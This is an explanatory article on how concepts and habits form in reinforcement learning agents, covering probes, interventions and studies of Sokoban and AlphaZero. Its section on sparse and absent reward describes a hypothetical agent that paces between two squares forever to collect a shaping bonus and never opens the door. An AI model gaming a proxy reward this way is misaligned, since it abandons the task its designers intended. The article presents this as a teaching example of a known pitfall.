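# How concepts emerge and become habitual in reinforcement learning agents

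## What do "concept" and "habit" mean for a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, a simulated robot or a language model. It isn't shown the correct action, unlike in supervised learning, where a program learns from examples labelled with the right answers. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, add that delay is another distinguishing feature, because an action can affect rewards that arrive long after it.

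As an agent learns in this way, it may start to respond similarly to situations that look different, and to repeat certain actions whenever those situations recur. Psychologists call the first a "concept" and the second a "habit", and researchers have applied both words to machines. In everyday use, the words are so loose that almost any trained program has many concepts and habits, so useful definitions must be strict enough that an agent could fail to meet them.

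### A corridor, a key and a door

An invented corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, can illustrate these terms. The agent starts on square 3 without a key and can move left or right. It picks up the key by stepping on square 1, and a door at square 5 opens when it enters that square with the key. Opening the door gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one run of the task. Every other move gives 0. Moving left from square 1 or right from square 5 leaves the agent where it is. The corridor also has wallpaper, whose pattern changes with each episode but doesn't affect movement or reward.

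At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action, and gets back a reward and the next observation. Here the observation is a picture of the whole corridor, showing the wallpaper, the agent, and the key, which is either on the floor or in the agent's hand. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which either maps each observation to a fixed action or gives each possible action a probability. Early in training some randomness is essential, because an agent that only repeated what had worked so far would never find anything better.

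This picture contains everything that matters, but in many tasks the agent observes only part of what it needs. If the agent saw only the square it was on, square 3 would look the same with the key as without it, and the agent would need a memory to know which way to go. The navigating agents in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) have such a memory. Each observation gives them limited information about the true state of the environment, and their network carries part of its activity forward from step to step.

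Reward by itself is a poor guide, since five of the six moves on the shortest route pay nothing. The agent needs an estimate of the reward still to come. The value of a situation is the sum of future rewards that the agent expects from there, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor, written $\gamma$, fixes how much less. In the convention that Sutton and Barto use, the next reward counts in full and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$:

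$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The return $G_t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent actually receives after time $t$, and value is the expected return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, being $k$ moves from the door has a value of $0.9^{k-1}$. On square 4 with the key, the agent is one move away, so the value is 1. From the starting position, it needs two moves to fetch the key and four more to reach the door, so the value is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59.

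| Square | Value without the key | Value with the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (the agent picks up the key on arrival) | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.810 |
| 3 | 0.590 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.531 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.478 | (the door opens and the episode ends) |

These numbers hold only for an agent that always takes the shortest route, because value depends on the policy. Sutton and Barto describe their own five-square corridor, where a walker starts in the middle, steps left or right at random, and earns 1 only by leaving at the right-hand end. With no discount, the middle square is worth 0.5 because half of these walks end on the right. If the walker always went right, the same square would be worth 1.

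The agent has to build its own version of the table from experience. In temporal-difference learning it does so after every move, by shifting its estimate for the situation it has just left towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the situation it has just entered:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\big]$$

The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves, and the quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. On the agent's first success, only the last move produces a nonzero error, and the estimate for square 4 with the key rises to 0.5. On the second success, that estimate rises to 0.75, and the estimate for square 3 with the key rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Value spreads back one move per run, so even if the agent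 takes the shortest route every time, its estimate for the starting position stays at 0 until the sixth run.

Agents turn these estimates into behaviour in two main ways. Some methods keep a value for each action in each situation and mostly pick the action with the highest value. One of these is Q-learning, which is probably the most used, according to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025). Other methods adjust the policy directly, so that actions that bring more reward become more probable. Either way, having the key reverses the choice on square 3 of the corridor. With the key, going right is worth 0.9 and going left 0.729. Without it, going left is worth 0.59 and going right 0.478.

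### What the hidden layers supply

The agent has to make a decision in eight situations in the corridor, four with the key and four without. A table with eight entries would be enough if the wallpaper were always the same. But the wallpaper has a hundred patterns, which makes 800 different pictures. If each picture has its own entry, learning about one doesn't change the entries for the other 799.

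Most current agents therefore use a deep neural network, which is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes the total through a non-linear function. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The training algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. All 800 pictures pass through the same weights, so an update made on one picture can make the estimates for others better or worse.

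*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a common way of dividing up such an agent. Everything up to the last hidden layer turns the input $s$ into a list of activity levels, $\phi(s)$, and the final layer merely takes a weighted sum of them:

$$V(s) = \langle \phi(s), \mathbf{W} \rangle$$

Because the last step is simple, the network distinguishes between situations mostly in the layers before it. An input's representation is the pattern of activity it produces in the hidden layers.

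In philosophy, "representation" has a stronger meaning. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several fields use the word, starts from the idea of an internal state that has content or stands in for something. It keeps the neutral term "internal state" for measured activity that may or may not qualify. When applied to a network, "representation" usually has only this neutral sense. Every picture of the corridor produces some hidden activity, even in an untrained network, but saying that any of this activity stands for the key is a further claim.

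### What makes something a concept

For a reinforcement learning agent, a concept is a property that different situations share and that the agent represents internally and uses to choose actions. In the corridor, the concept worth learning is "holding the key". An agent that has learned this concept groups all the pictures in which it carries the key, whatever the square or wallpaper. Its hidden activity differs depending on whether it has the key, and that difference helps determine whether it goes left or right.

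Each of these conditions excludes a case that the others would let through. Imagine an agent trained in a corridor whose door opens without a key. Its hidden activity may well differ between pictures with the key and pictures without, simply because the pictures differ, but it walks right in both cases. It represents the property and makes no use of it. Now imagine an agent with a table of 800 correct entries. It behaves perfectly, and nothing inside it corresponds to the key as such. Or a network might have a unit that becomes active for one single picture and sends the agent right. That is internal and it affects action, but it groups nothing. (Researchers check for internal marks with probes, small classifiers that read a property from hidden activity, and for use with interventions, deliberate changes to that activity.)

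Other definitions are stricter, though there is no agreed standard, as *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) points out. The paper turns the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of concepts into tests for neural networks. Fodor requires that concepts apply to things in the world and that they act as causes and effects in the mind, and the definition for agents keeps both requirements in some form. He also requires that concepts combine into larger ones and that different people can share the same concept. These last two requirements are reasonable for language, but they would rule out too much in the corridor. An agent could use "holding the key" flawlessly without ever combining it with another concept, and it could rely on a grouping that no human has ever had a use for.

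The line between a concept and a memorised case is harder to draw than the table of 800 entries suggests. Sutton and Barto describe methods that store past examples and, when a new situation comes up, return the value of the nearest stored one. The result depends on how "nearest" is measured. If the measure compares pixels, the wallpaper counts for much more than the key, because it covers most of the picture. An agent with the key, facing familiar stripes, would match its situation to an earlier picture with the same stripes and no key, and would turn left. But if the measure gave great weight to the key and none to the wallpaper, the same method would handle a new pattern without trouble, and it would be fair to say that the measure contained the concept. So having a concept is partly a matter of degree, which depends on how much learning about one picture carries over to others that share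 the property and how little it carries over to those that don't.

A concept is also not the same thing as a word. Lovering and Pavlick treat concepts and word meanings as interchangeable for their purposes, but grant that people can have concepts they cannot express precisely in language. The mismatch can be worse with an agent, because the researcher supplies the words. In all eight corridor situations, "I am holding the key" is true exactly when "the right move is to the right" is true. A network could represent only the second property and still score perfectly. It would still have a concept, but the label "holding the key" would be wrong. To separate the two properties, a researcher would have to change the task, for instance by swapping the positions of the key and door in half the episodes, so that the agent sometimes has to go left when it holds the key.

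### What makes something a habit

A habit is a learnt response that the situation triggers and that persists when its outcome loses value. This definition is sharper than Sutton and Barto's, which follows psychologists in describing habits as behaviour that an appropriate stimulus triggers and that then runs more or less automatically. Their description fits a well-practised skill equally well. Outcome devaluation, a test psychologists devised for animals, checks whether a response persists in this way. The experimenter makes the outcome worthless and then, before the agent has had any chance to relearn the action, observes whether it continues.

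Suppose a trained agent in the corridor fetches the key and opens the door in six moves. The experimenter takes the agent out of the task and shows it the door opening by itself several times, with a reward of 0. The experimenter then returns the agent to square 3, holding the key, and checks whether it still goes right.

Whether an agent keeps choosing an action after the reward for it disappears depends on what the agent has stored. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between model-based and model-free methods. A model-based agent stores a model of its world, which includes the likely results of each action and the rewards attached to them. A model-free agent stores only the answers to particular questions, such as "how much reward will follow if I go right?". Suppose that going right from square 3 leads to a door that used to give a reward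 but no longer does. A model-based agent can work out that going right leads to the door and that the door now gives no reward, so it has no reason to go. A model-free agent has only a stored value, say 0.9, for going right from square 3. That value contains no information about the door, so the agent keeps going right until enough unrewarded trips have lowered it.

Neither skill nor frequency determines whether a behavior is a habit. The model-based agent's six moves were as fast and error-free as the model-free agent's, but it stopped when they became pointless. An agent may open the door ten thousand times because opening it still earns reward, and it may have a habit that rarely shows because the situation that triggers it is rare.

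Under this definition, everything a purely model-free agent learns is a habit from the start, because the agent never had any information about outcomes that practice could make it ignore. When an action *becomes* habitual is therefore a clear question only for animals, and for agents that combine a model with stored values and can shift between them.

The two definitions are connected because a habit needs a triggering situation, and the agent's concepts determine which situations count as the same. If the trigger is one memorised image, new wallpaper is enough to break the habit, but if it is the concept "holding the key", the agent will make the pointless walk to the door even in corridors it has never seen.

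### Frequent, sparse and absent reward

Reward is sparse when it is zero for almost every action the agent takes. The corridor is a mild case. An agent that chooses left or right by tossing a coin needs 34 moves on average to open the door for the first time, while the shortest route takes six. The difficulty grows quickly with size. In a corridor of fifty squares, just getting from the key to the door would take the same agent 2,450 moves on average.

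Rewarding progress would make rewards more frequent, but Sutton and Barto warn that extra rewards meant to help an agent can lead it away from the goal. Suppose the agent in the corridor receives 0.3 for every step to the right while it has the key, with no penalty for stepping back. From square 4, going through the door is now worth 1.3, while pacing between squares 4 and 3 forever is worth about 1.42, so an agent that learns to maximize its reward will never open the door.

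An agent can also learn without any reward. While wandering the corridor with no door and no reward, it can still record that a step left from square 3 leads to square 2. Spontaneous learning comes from exposure or exploration with no task reward, while reward-driven learning is change that depends on reward being given. The distinction is about what causes a change, so it does not correspond exactly to how often a task gives reward. In the sparse corridor, an agent whose value table starts at 0 has a temporal-difference error of exactly 0 on every move before the first success, so it learns nothing about value. If it also has a model of the corridor, that model can be improving throughout this period.

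An agent that generates its own reward is a borderline case. Some designs add an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the agent's own program computes for reaching something new or getting better at prediction. The bonus can pass through the same temporal-difference update as any other reward, but what the agent learns this way still counts as spontaneous because the task itself provided no reward.

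## How can researchers tell that an agent has a concept?

Researchers can't tell whether an agent has a concept just by watching it play. In the corridor, the table of 800 entries plays exactly as well as a network that groups the pictures by the key. The table would fail if the wallpaper changed, and researchers have used behavioural tests of this general kind on agents that play the board game Hex. But a behavioural test can't locate the grouping inside the network. To do that, researchers have to check whether the property can be read from the network's hidden activity, and then whether the agent's choices depend on it.

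### Linear probes

To build a probe for "holding the key", a researcher runs the trained agent and saves, at every step, the activity of one hidden layer together with a label, "key" or "no key". A separate classifier then learns to predict the label from the activity, while the agent's own weights stay fixed. In a linear probe, each class $k$ has its own list of weights, $\mathbf{w}_k$. The probe multiplies each unit's activity by the matching weight and adds up the results to get a score called a logit:

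$$l_k = \mathbf{w}_k^{\top}\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ is the list of activity levels, and the probe picks the class with the highest logit. For example, in a layer with two units, the probe might learn the weights (1.5, −1) for "key" and (−1, 0.5) for "no key". If a picture produces the activity (2, 1), the logits are 2 for "key" and −1.5 for "no key", which the standard conversion turns into a 97% probability of "key".

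The researcher then tests the probe on episodes outside its training data. Accuracy is a fair score if the classes are about equally common. If one class dominates, a probe can get high accuracy by always predicting it, so researchers often use the macro F1 score instead. For each class, precision $P$ is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of that class's examples that the probe correctly identifies. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro F1 is the unweighted average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

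Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful classifier might use the network's activity to compute a property that the network itself had not computed. However, a linear probe can miss a property that is present in a form no weighted sum can pick out. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the position from them, which it learned to do almost perfectly. During training, a linear probe on those 32 numbers got worse at telling whether White had a queen, although the network was still recovering that fact from the same numbers. A small neural network used as a probe tracked the information better.

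A high score also needs careful interpretation. The key is visible in every picture of the corridor, so a probe trained on raw pixels might find it too. In that case, success on the hidden layer would not be evidence that the agent had learned anything. Training the same kind of probe on the raw input shows how much of the score doesn't depend on what the agent learned.

An untrained copy of the network is usually a stricter control, because layers with random weights also transform the input and may make a property easier to read. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, froze the image-processing layers of game-playing agents at their random starting values and trained only the layers after them. Two of the three Pong agents trained with the same recipe still reached expert scores, so random layers can pass on a great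 deal of useful information. Anything a probe could read from those frozen layers would not have been learned from reward.

Researchers can check the probe itself by training it on random labels. For example, they can toss a coin to assign each of the corridor's eight situations to group A or group B, keep the groups the same for every wallpaper, and train a probe to tell A from B. Representing this grouping would not help any agent with its task. If the probe learns it almost as well as it learned "holding the key", the layer merely keeps the eight situations far enough apart for a classifier to sort them into arbitrary groups, and the good score for the key is not a sign of a concept.

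### Readable but unused

A probe that passes all these controls shows only that the property can be decoded from the network. The agent may not use it, as in the case of the agent whose door opens without a key. Deep networks contain a lot of information that the final layer does not use, and a property can also be decodable just because it tends to occur together with another one that the network does use.

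Pálsson and Björnsson measured how much individual concepts matter to the network that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. The network learns from positions generated by another program, Leela Chess Zero, so it is not a reinforcement learning agent, but the logic of probing is the same. They retrained the network six times, each time leaving out all positions that showed one concept, such as only one side having a pair of bishops. Each retrained version then played 9,000 games against the full version, and they used its loss in Elo points, the standard chess rating, to measure how much the missing concept mattered.

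Probes could detect "bishop pair advantage" and "knight pair advantage" almost equally well in the full network. But leaving positions with the first out of training lowered the Elo rating by 21.7 points, while leaving out those with the second lowered it by only 10.0. Across the six concepts, the linear probe's accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with importance. Subtracting the score from an untrained network should have helped, but it lowered the correlation to 0.64. Using the drop in accuracy between the full network and one trained without the concept raised it to 0.83, or 0.92 with a neural-network probe. Six concepts are too few to put much weight on the exact figures, and leaving out positions may also remove other useful lessons. The bishop and knight results still show that two properties can be equally easy to detect but differ greatly in importance.

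### Interventions

To find out whether an agent uses a property, a researcher can change the hidden activity and see whether the agent acts accordingly. A linear probe supplies the means, because its weights for a class form a direction in the space of possible activity. The researcher adds that direction to the activity while the agent is running:

$$\mathbf{g}' = \mathbf{g} + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}_k$$

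$\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Suppose the agent is on square 3 without the key, and its two hidden units have the activity (−1, 1). The probe's logits are −2.5 for "key" and 1.5 for "no key". Adding the "key" weights with $\alpha = 1$ changes the activity to (0.5, 0) and the logits to 0.75 and −0.5, so the probe's prediction changes to "key" although the picture still shows the key on the floor. If the agent uses this activity as its record of whether it has the key, it should turn right. An agent whose door never needed a key was already going right and would keep doing so.

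Pushing a network's activity along a concept's direction can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the concept. A strong enough push moves the activity outside the range that occurred in training, where the network's output can be unpredictable. Researchers therefore repeat the test with random vectors of similar length, and they state beforehand which action they expect the concept's direction to produce.

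The direction may still have the wrong label, because adding "key" and adding "go right" both turn the agent right in the ordinary corridor. A better test would use an agent trained with the key and door sometimes swapped. When they are swapped, adding "key" should send the agent left, towards the door, while adding "go right" should still send it right.

Researchers can also delete activity instead of adding to it. In Norton's agents, the first trained layer after the frozen ones had 64 units, and the number of active ones ranged from 11 or fewer in Pong to about 42 in Space Invaders. Removing the active units reduced play to the level of random moves in all four games tested. The agents therefore needed those units, but this result was inevitable if nearly all of the layer's output came from them, and it doesn't show which properties they encoded. Deleting a single concept is harder. Pálsson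 and Björnsson cite earlier work in which attempts to erase a concept with a probe left part of it behind and sometimes destroyed other information the network needed.

### Planning in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied the full sequence of probes, controls and interventions to one agent. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. It learned by a model-free method over 250 million steps. Its network has three layers with memory, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times, and each round of updates is called a "tick".

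The authors wanted to know whether this agent plans, that is, whether it chooses moves by predicting and comparing their later consequences. They guessed that a planning agent would store predictions about individual squares, and defined two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto this square, or "never" if it won't step there again in the episode.
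- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square, or "never".

Both are about the future, so researchers could label the squares only after an episode had finished. The comparison with raw input is more informative here than it would be for the key in the corridor, because no square of the board shows where the agent will walk.

Each probe received the 32 numbers for one square in one layer and had only 160 weights, which left little room for memorising. It was trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 new ones. For agent approach direction, the average F1 scores over the five classes were 0.80, 0.86 and 0.85 in the three layers, against 0.23 for a probe on the raw contents of the square. For box push direction, they were 0.87, 0.93 and 0.87, against 0.25. Accuracy would have been the wrong score because a probe can do well on it by almost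 always giving the most common answer. The raw-input probe for agent approach answered "never" almost everywhere, and its F1 was 0.90 on that class but zero on "up", "down" and "left".

A single square of raw input is a weak baseline, so the researchers also gave the probes larger patches. With a 3 × 3 patch, the raw-input score for agent approach doubled to 0.46, while the score from the third layer rose only from 0.85 to 0.90. The agent apparently stores its prediction about a square mostly at the corresponding position in the network.

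When the researchers applied the probes to all 64 squares at once, the answers usually formed a plan, with arrows leading from boxes to targets. The plan changed from tick to tick as routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In one level, the plan first sent a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the way to another box. A few ticks later, the agent had replaced this route with a longer one that left the corridor open. The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The longer it waited, the better the plan matched what it went on to do.

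This part of the evidence comes mostly from selected examples, but a test of behaviour supports it. In some hand-made levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has a box at its far end. If the agent searches backwards from the far end, a longer corridor should take more thinking. The agent solved at least half the levels with two-square corridors without any extra time, but it needed to stand still for three steps to do as well with 14-square corridors.

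The researchers intervened in levels that offered a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step, they added the direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and at first they also added the appropriate arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the agent itself had to take the detour, and in another 200 it had to push a box the long way round.

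| Layer changed | Agent's detour, probe directions | Agent's detour, random directions | Box's detour, probe directions | Box's detour, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked better than one might expect. Their success rates also varied greatly, with some of the five sets tested working often and others hardly ever. The 56.2% for boxes in the first layer is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem on its own, while the third-layer results leave much less doubt.

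In a further set of 200 levels, the agent fails every level unless it has extra time to compute. Adding the right directions enabled it to solve levels of this kind without the extra time. This answers the objection that any disturbance might put an agent off its best route, because disturbances don't usually make an agent better at puzzles.

The concepts appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes for each one. The probes' scores rose mostly during this period and improved only slightly afterwards. This rise suggests that training produced the readable plan and that the architecture alone did not, which helps with a weakness of the raw-input control. Over the same checkpoints, the agent began to solve more levels when it had time to think, and this improvement was strongly correlated with the probes'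 scores. The correlation is modest evidence on its own, since many things improve together during training, but it fits with the interventions.

So a model-free method can produce a network that works out consequences before it acts. "Model-free" describes only how the agent learned, not what its network came to contain. It is unclear how general this result is. In their conference slides, Bush and colleagues describe their evidence from a Sokoban network without memory as preliminary, and an agent in a small version of Pac-Man seems to plan differently. The researchers' method also depended on guessing which concepts the agent used. If they had guessed wrong, they could not have learned from the poor scores what it used instead.

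### Concepts that nobody listed in advance

AlphaZero is a good place to look for concepts that people might not guess, because it learned chess by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that many of its representations correspond to human chess concepts, but a search that starts from human concepts cannot find any others. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues started instead from AlphaZero's hidden activity, without specifying concepts in advance.

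The preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that can pass from one learner to another. It treats a concept as a direction in the network's hidden activity, preferably one in which most entries are zero. Many such directions exist, and most are of no interest, so the authors kept only concepts that were new compared with what human games contain and teachable, meaning that another network could learn them from examples.

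The researchers then taught the remaining concepts to four chess grandmasters and measured what they learned. All four improved. This evidence is unusual because it doesn't require a researcher to name the concept. If people can learn a pattern from examples and apply it, the pattern groups different positions in a way that humans can use too. But only four players took part, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style of play. The method also assumes that the network stores its concepts as directions. And the teachability filter would remove any concept too strange for anyone to learn, even if AlphaZero relied on it heavily.

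Another approach takes one unit at a time and searches for a description of when it is active. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for agents that play Blackjack or land a simulated spacecraft. They wrote the basic concepts by hand, such as "the player's cards add up to 17". For each unit, a search program combined up to five of these concepts with "and", "or" and "not" to find the formula that best matched the states in which the unit was active. They measured the match by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of states where the unit is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. If a unit is active in 300 states and a formula is true in 320, with an overlap of 280, the similarity is 280/340, or about 0.82.

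One Blackjack unit matched the formula "the player has 17 to 21" with a similarity of 0.92. Its connections to the output favoured "stick" (taking no more cards) over "hit" (taking another), which is sensible play with those hands. Another unit's best-matching formula, a mixture of strong hands and the dealer's ten, reached a similarity of only 0.60, so it misses much of what that unit does.

Jiang and colleagues checked their descriptions by changing the state of the game. When they lowered the player's total from 20 to 14, the unit for high totals switched off and the agent changed from "stick" to "hit". This doesn't show that the unit caused the agent to change its action, because any competent player would do the same, and the new total also altered the activity of many other units. To show that it did, they would have had to change the unit's activity while keeping the cards the same.

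Single units are also often the wrong thing to describe. A network can represent more properties than a layer has units, in which case each unit carries parts of many properties and each property is spread over many units, as *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains for networks that control robots. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a second network that turns the hidden activity $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the activity from that list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual objective:

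$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}))\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x})\rVert_1\Big]$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total size of the features, so that most of them are zero for any given input. Giving each recurring property its own feature often keeps the combined penalty lowest. Some versions limit the number of nonzero features directly. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of robot policies that follow written instructions, uses a version with 2,048 features that keeps only the 64 largest for each input.

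People still have to work out what the features mean. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies an agent whose moves involve choosing a shape and a bucket, compares each feature with concepts that humans have defined. The score is precision, which measures how often the concept applies when the feature is active. The autoencoder must also predict the agent's preferences among actions from the same features, which encourages it to keep information relevant to choice. This brings the features closer to what the agent uses, but a feature that helps predict an action may not help cause it. A feature can also be an accident of how the autoencoder trained, a serious concern reflected in the title of *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* For now, features are best treated as candidates to test with interventions.

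### How many dimensions a representation uses

Effective rank doesn't look for any particular concept. It estimates how many independent directions a layer's activity makes real use of. To compute it, a researcher arranges the activity in a table $\Phi$, with one row for each situation and one column for each unit. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value $\sigma_i$, which measures how much of the activity lies along it. With the singular values in descending order and $d$ of them in total, the effective rank is the smallest number of directions that account for all but a share $\delta$ of the sum:

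$$\text{rank}_\delta(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 1-\delta\right\}$$

Suppose a layer of four units has the singular values 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 10. With a tolerance of 10%, the chosen directions must account for at least 9. The first direction accounts for 8 and the first two for 9, so the effective rank is 2. With a tolerance of 5%, the effective rank would be 3, so effective ranks are comparable only if they use the same tolerance.

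When effective rank falls, the network represents its inputs in fewer independent ways, and if it falls very low, the network may be unable to tell apart situations that call for different actions. But effective rank doesn't show which distinctions the network has kept. A network for the corridor could play perfectly with at most two directions by representing only "key" or "no key", while an untrained network might use dozens of directions and play at random. The number of dimensions an agent needs also depends on the task. In Norton's experiments, agents played a predictable version of Pong with as few as one to three active units out of 64, so the rank of that layer can't have been more than three. In a less predictable version, an agent with five active units got stuck at a score of 14, while agents with seven and eleven scored above 18.

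### A definition for properties the agent never sees

In *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019) asked what it would take for an agent to have a concept of something that, unlike the key in the corridor, never appears in its input. They used projective simulation, a type of reinforcement learning agent whose internal steps an observer can inspect, in an imaginary physics laboratory with 27 objects.

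Every object has a mass, a size and an electric charge, each with three possible values, and the 27 objects cover all the combinations. The agent sees only the object's number, from 1 to 27. It picks one of six experiments, such as putting the object on a scale, and predicts one of three outcomes. A correct prediction earns a reward. Each hidden property alone determines the outcomes of two experiments. For any object, six of the 18 possible predictions are right, so random guessing succeeds a third of the time.

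Over five million rounds, an agent could memorise the right answer for all 162 pairs of object and experiment, so the authors require more than correct predictions. Under their operational definition, which a fixed procedure can check, an agent has the abstract concepts only if an observer can examine the structure it uses to make predictions and find counterparts of the hidden variables that determine the outcomes. In this laboratory, there should be three such counterparts. An agent that has "mass" can hit an object, see how it moves, and use that to predict what the scale will show. An agent with all three concepts could do one experiment for each property and predict the other three results, whereas a memorising agent would have to try all six experiments. The authors found that agents with identifiable variables were noticeably better at applying old knowledge to new experiences.

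The definition is stricter than a probe, since merely being able to read a property from the network wouldn't satisfy it, and it ties having a concept to what the concept is useful for. It works neatly because Ried and colleagues built the laboratory, knew that it had three hidden variables, and modified the agent to give it room for them. Nobody can count the hidden variables of chess in the same way. Ried and colleagues doubted that conventional reinforcement learning produced any discernible conceptual structure. The Sokoban agent is strong evidence against this, since its network holds a plan although nobody designed it to.

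## In what order do concepts appear during training?

A probe trained on a finished agent can show that the agent has a concept, but not when the concept appeared. To find out when, researchers fit new probes to checkpoints saved during training, as in the Sokoban study, where the planning concepts appeared early. The best-known studies of this kind date from 2022 and concern AlphaZero, which trains without human games. Since then, researchers have also tracked where agents look, how their hidden activity is organised, and how their behaviour changes from stage to stage.

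### Material comes before king safety

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. For each chess position, the network outputs a probability for every move and a value, its prediction of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone. The network then learns to match the search's choices and to predict who won. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps, saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and examined the network without the search.

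In their study, a concept is any function that assigns a number to a position. Some of these functions came from Stockfish 8, whose evaluation includes separate scores for material (the pieces each side has), mobility and king safety. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, for details such as forks, pins and pawn structure. They trained a separate linear probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 blocks of layers, and did this at many checkpoints. To get training data, they took 100,000 randomly chosen games from ChessBase, an archive of human chess, removed duplicate positions, and used up to 100,000 of the remaining positions for each probe. For comparison, they also trained probes on the raw board and on random targets.

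For concepts with graded values, they scored the probes on new positions by the coefficient of determination:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

Here $c_m$ is the concept's true value in position $m$, $\hat{c}_m$ is the probe's estimate, and $\bar{c}$ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always outputs $\bar{c}$ scores 0.

Many concepts became easier for probes to read after about 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through training. The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation did very badly at first, improved substantially only after 16,000 steps, and levelled off at 128,000. A second training run gave similar results. In well-trained networks, the probe score for threats peaked in an early block and fell steeply in later blocks, so probes on the last layer alone could have missed this concept.

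To see which concepts went into AlphaZero's judgement of who was winning, the researchers approximated the network's value output with a simple formula:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c} + b)$$

The list $\mathbf{c}$ holds six Stockfish concepts, and the tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. The researchers refitted the weights $\mathbf{w}$ at each checkpoint. Material began to count in the formula at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. The weights are part of the formula, not the network, so a concept could gain weight merely because it tends to occur alongside something else that AlphaZero evaluates.

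Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, studied games between checkpoints before he saw any of the measurements. He thought the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material poorly in complicated exchanges and the version from 32,000 evaluated it soundly. In his view, the version from 64,000 differed from the 32,000-step version mainly in how it handled king safety. His assessment matches the order of the weights well. Kramnik also suspected that tactical skill came before positional skill, but the evidence is thin. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in tactical openings and 343 in positional ones.

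Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, applied the same probing method to much smaller agents on boards of 4 × 5 and 6 × 6 squares. On the 4 × 5 board, material was again the first concept to appear. A probe could detect whether the opponent's queen was under threat after about 30 rounds of 250 games each, and whether checkmate was available after about 50 rounds. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that a beginner wins mostly by accident, and that having more pieces makes this more likely. If so, concepts appear early when they predict reward for a player who is still bad at the game. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the reward.

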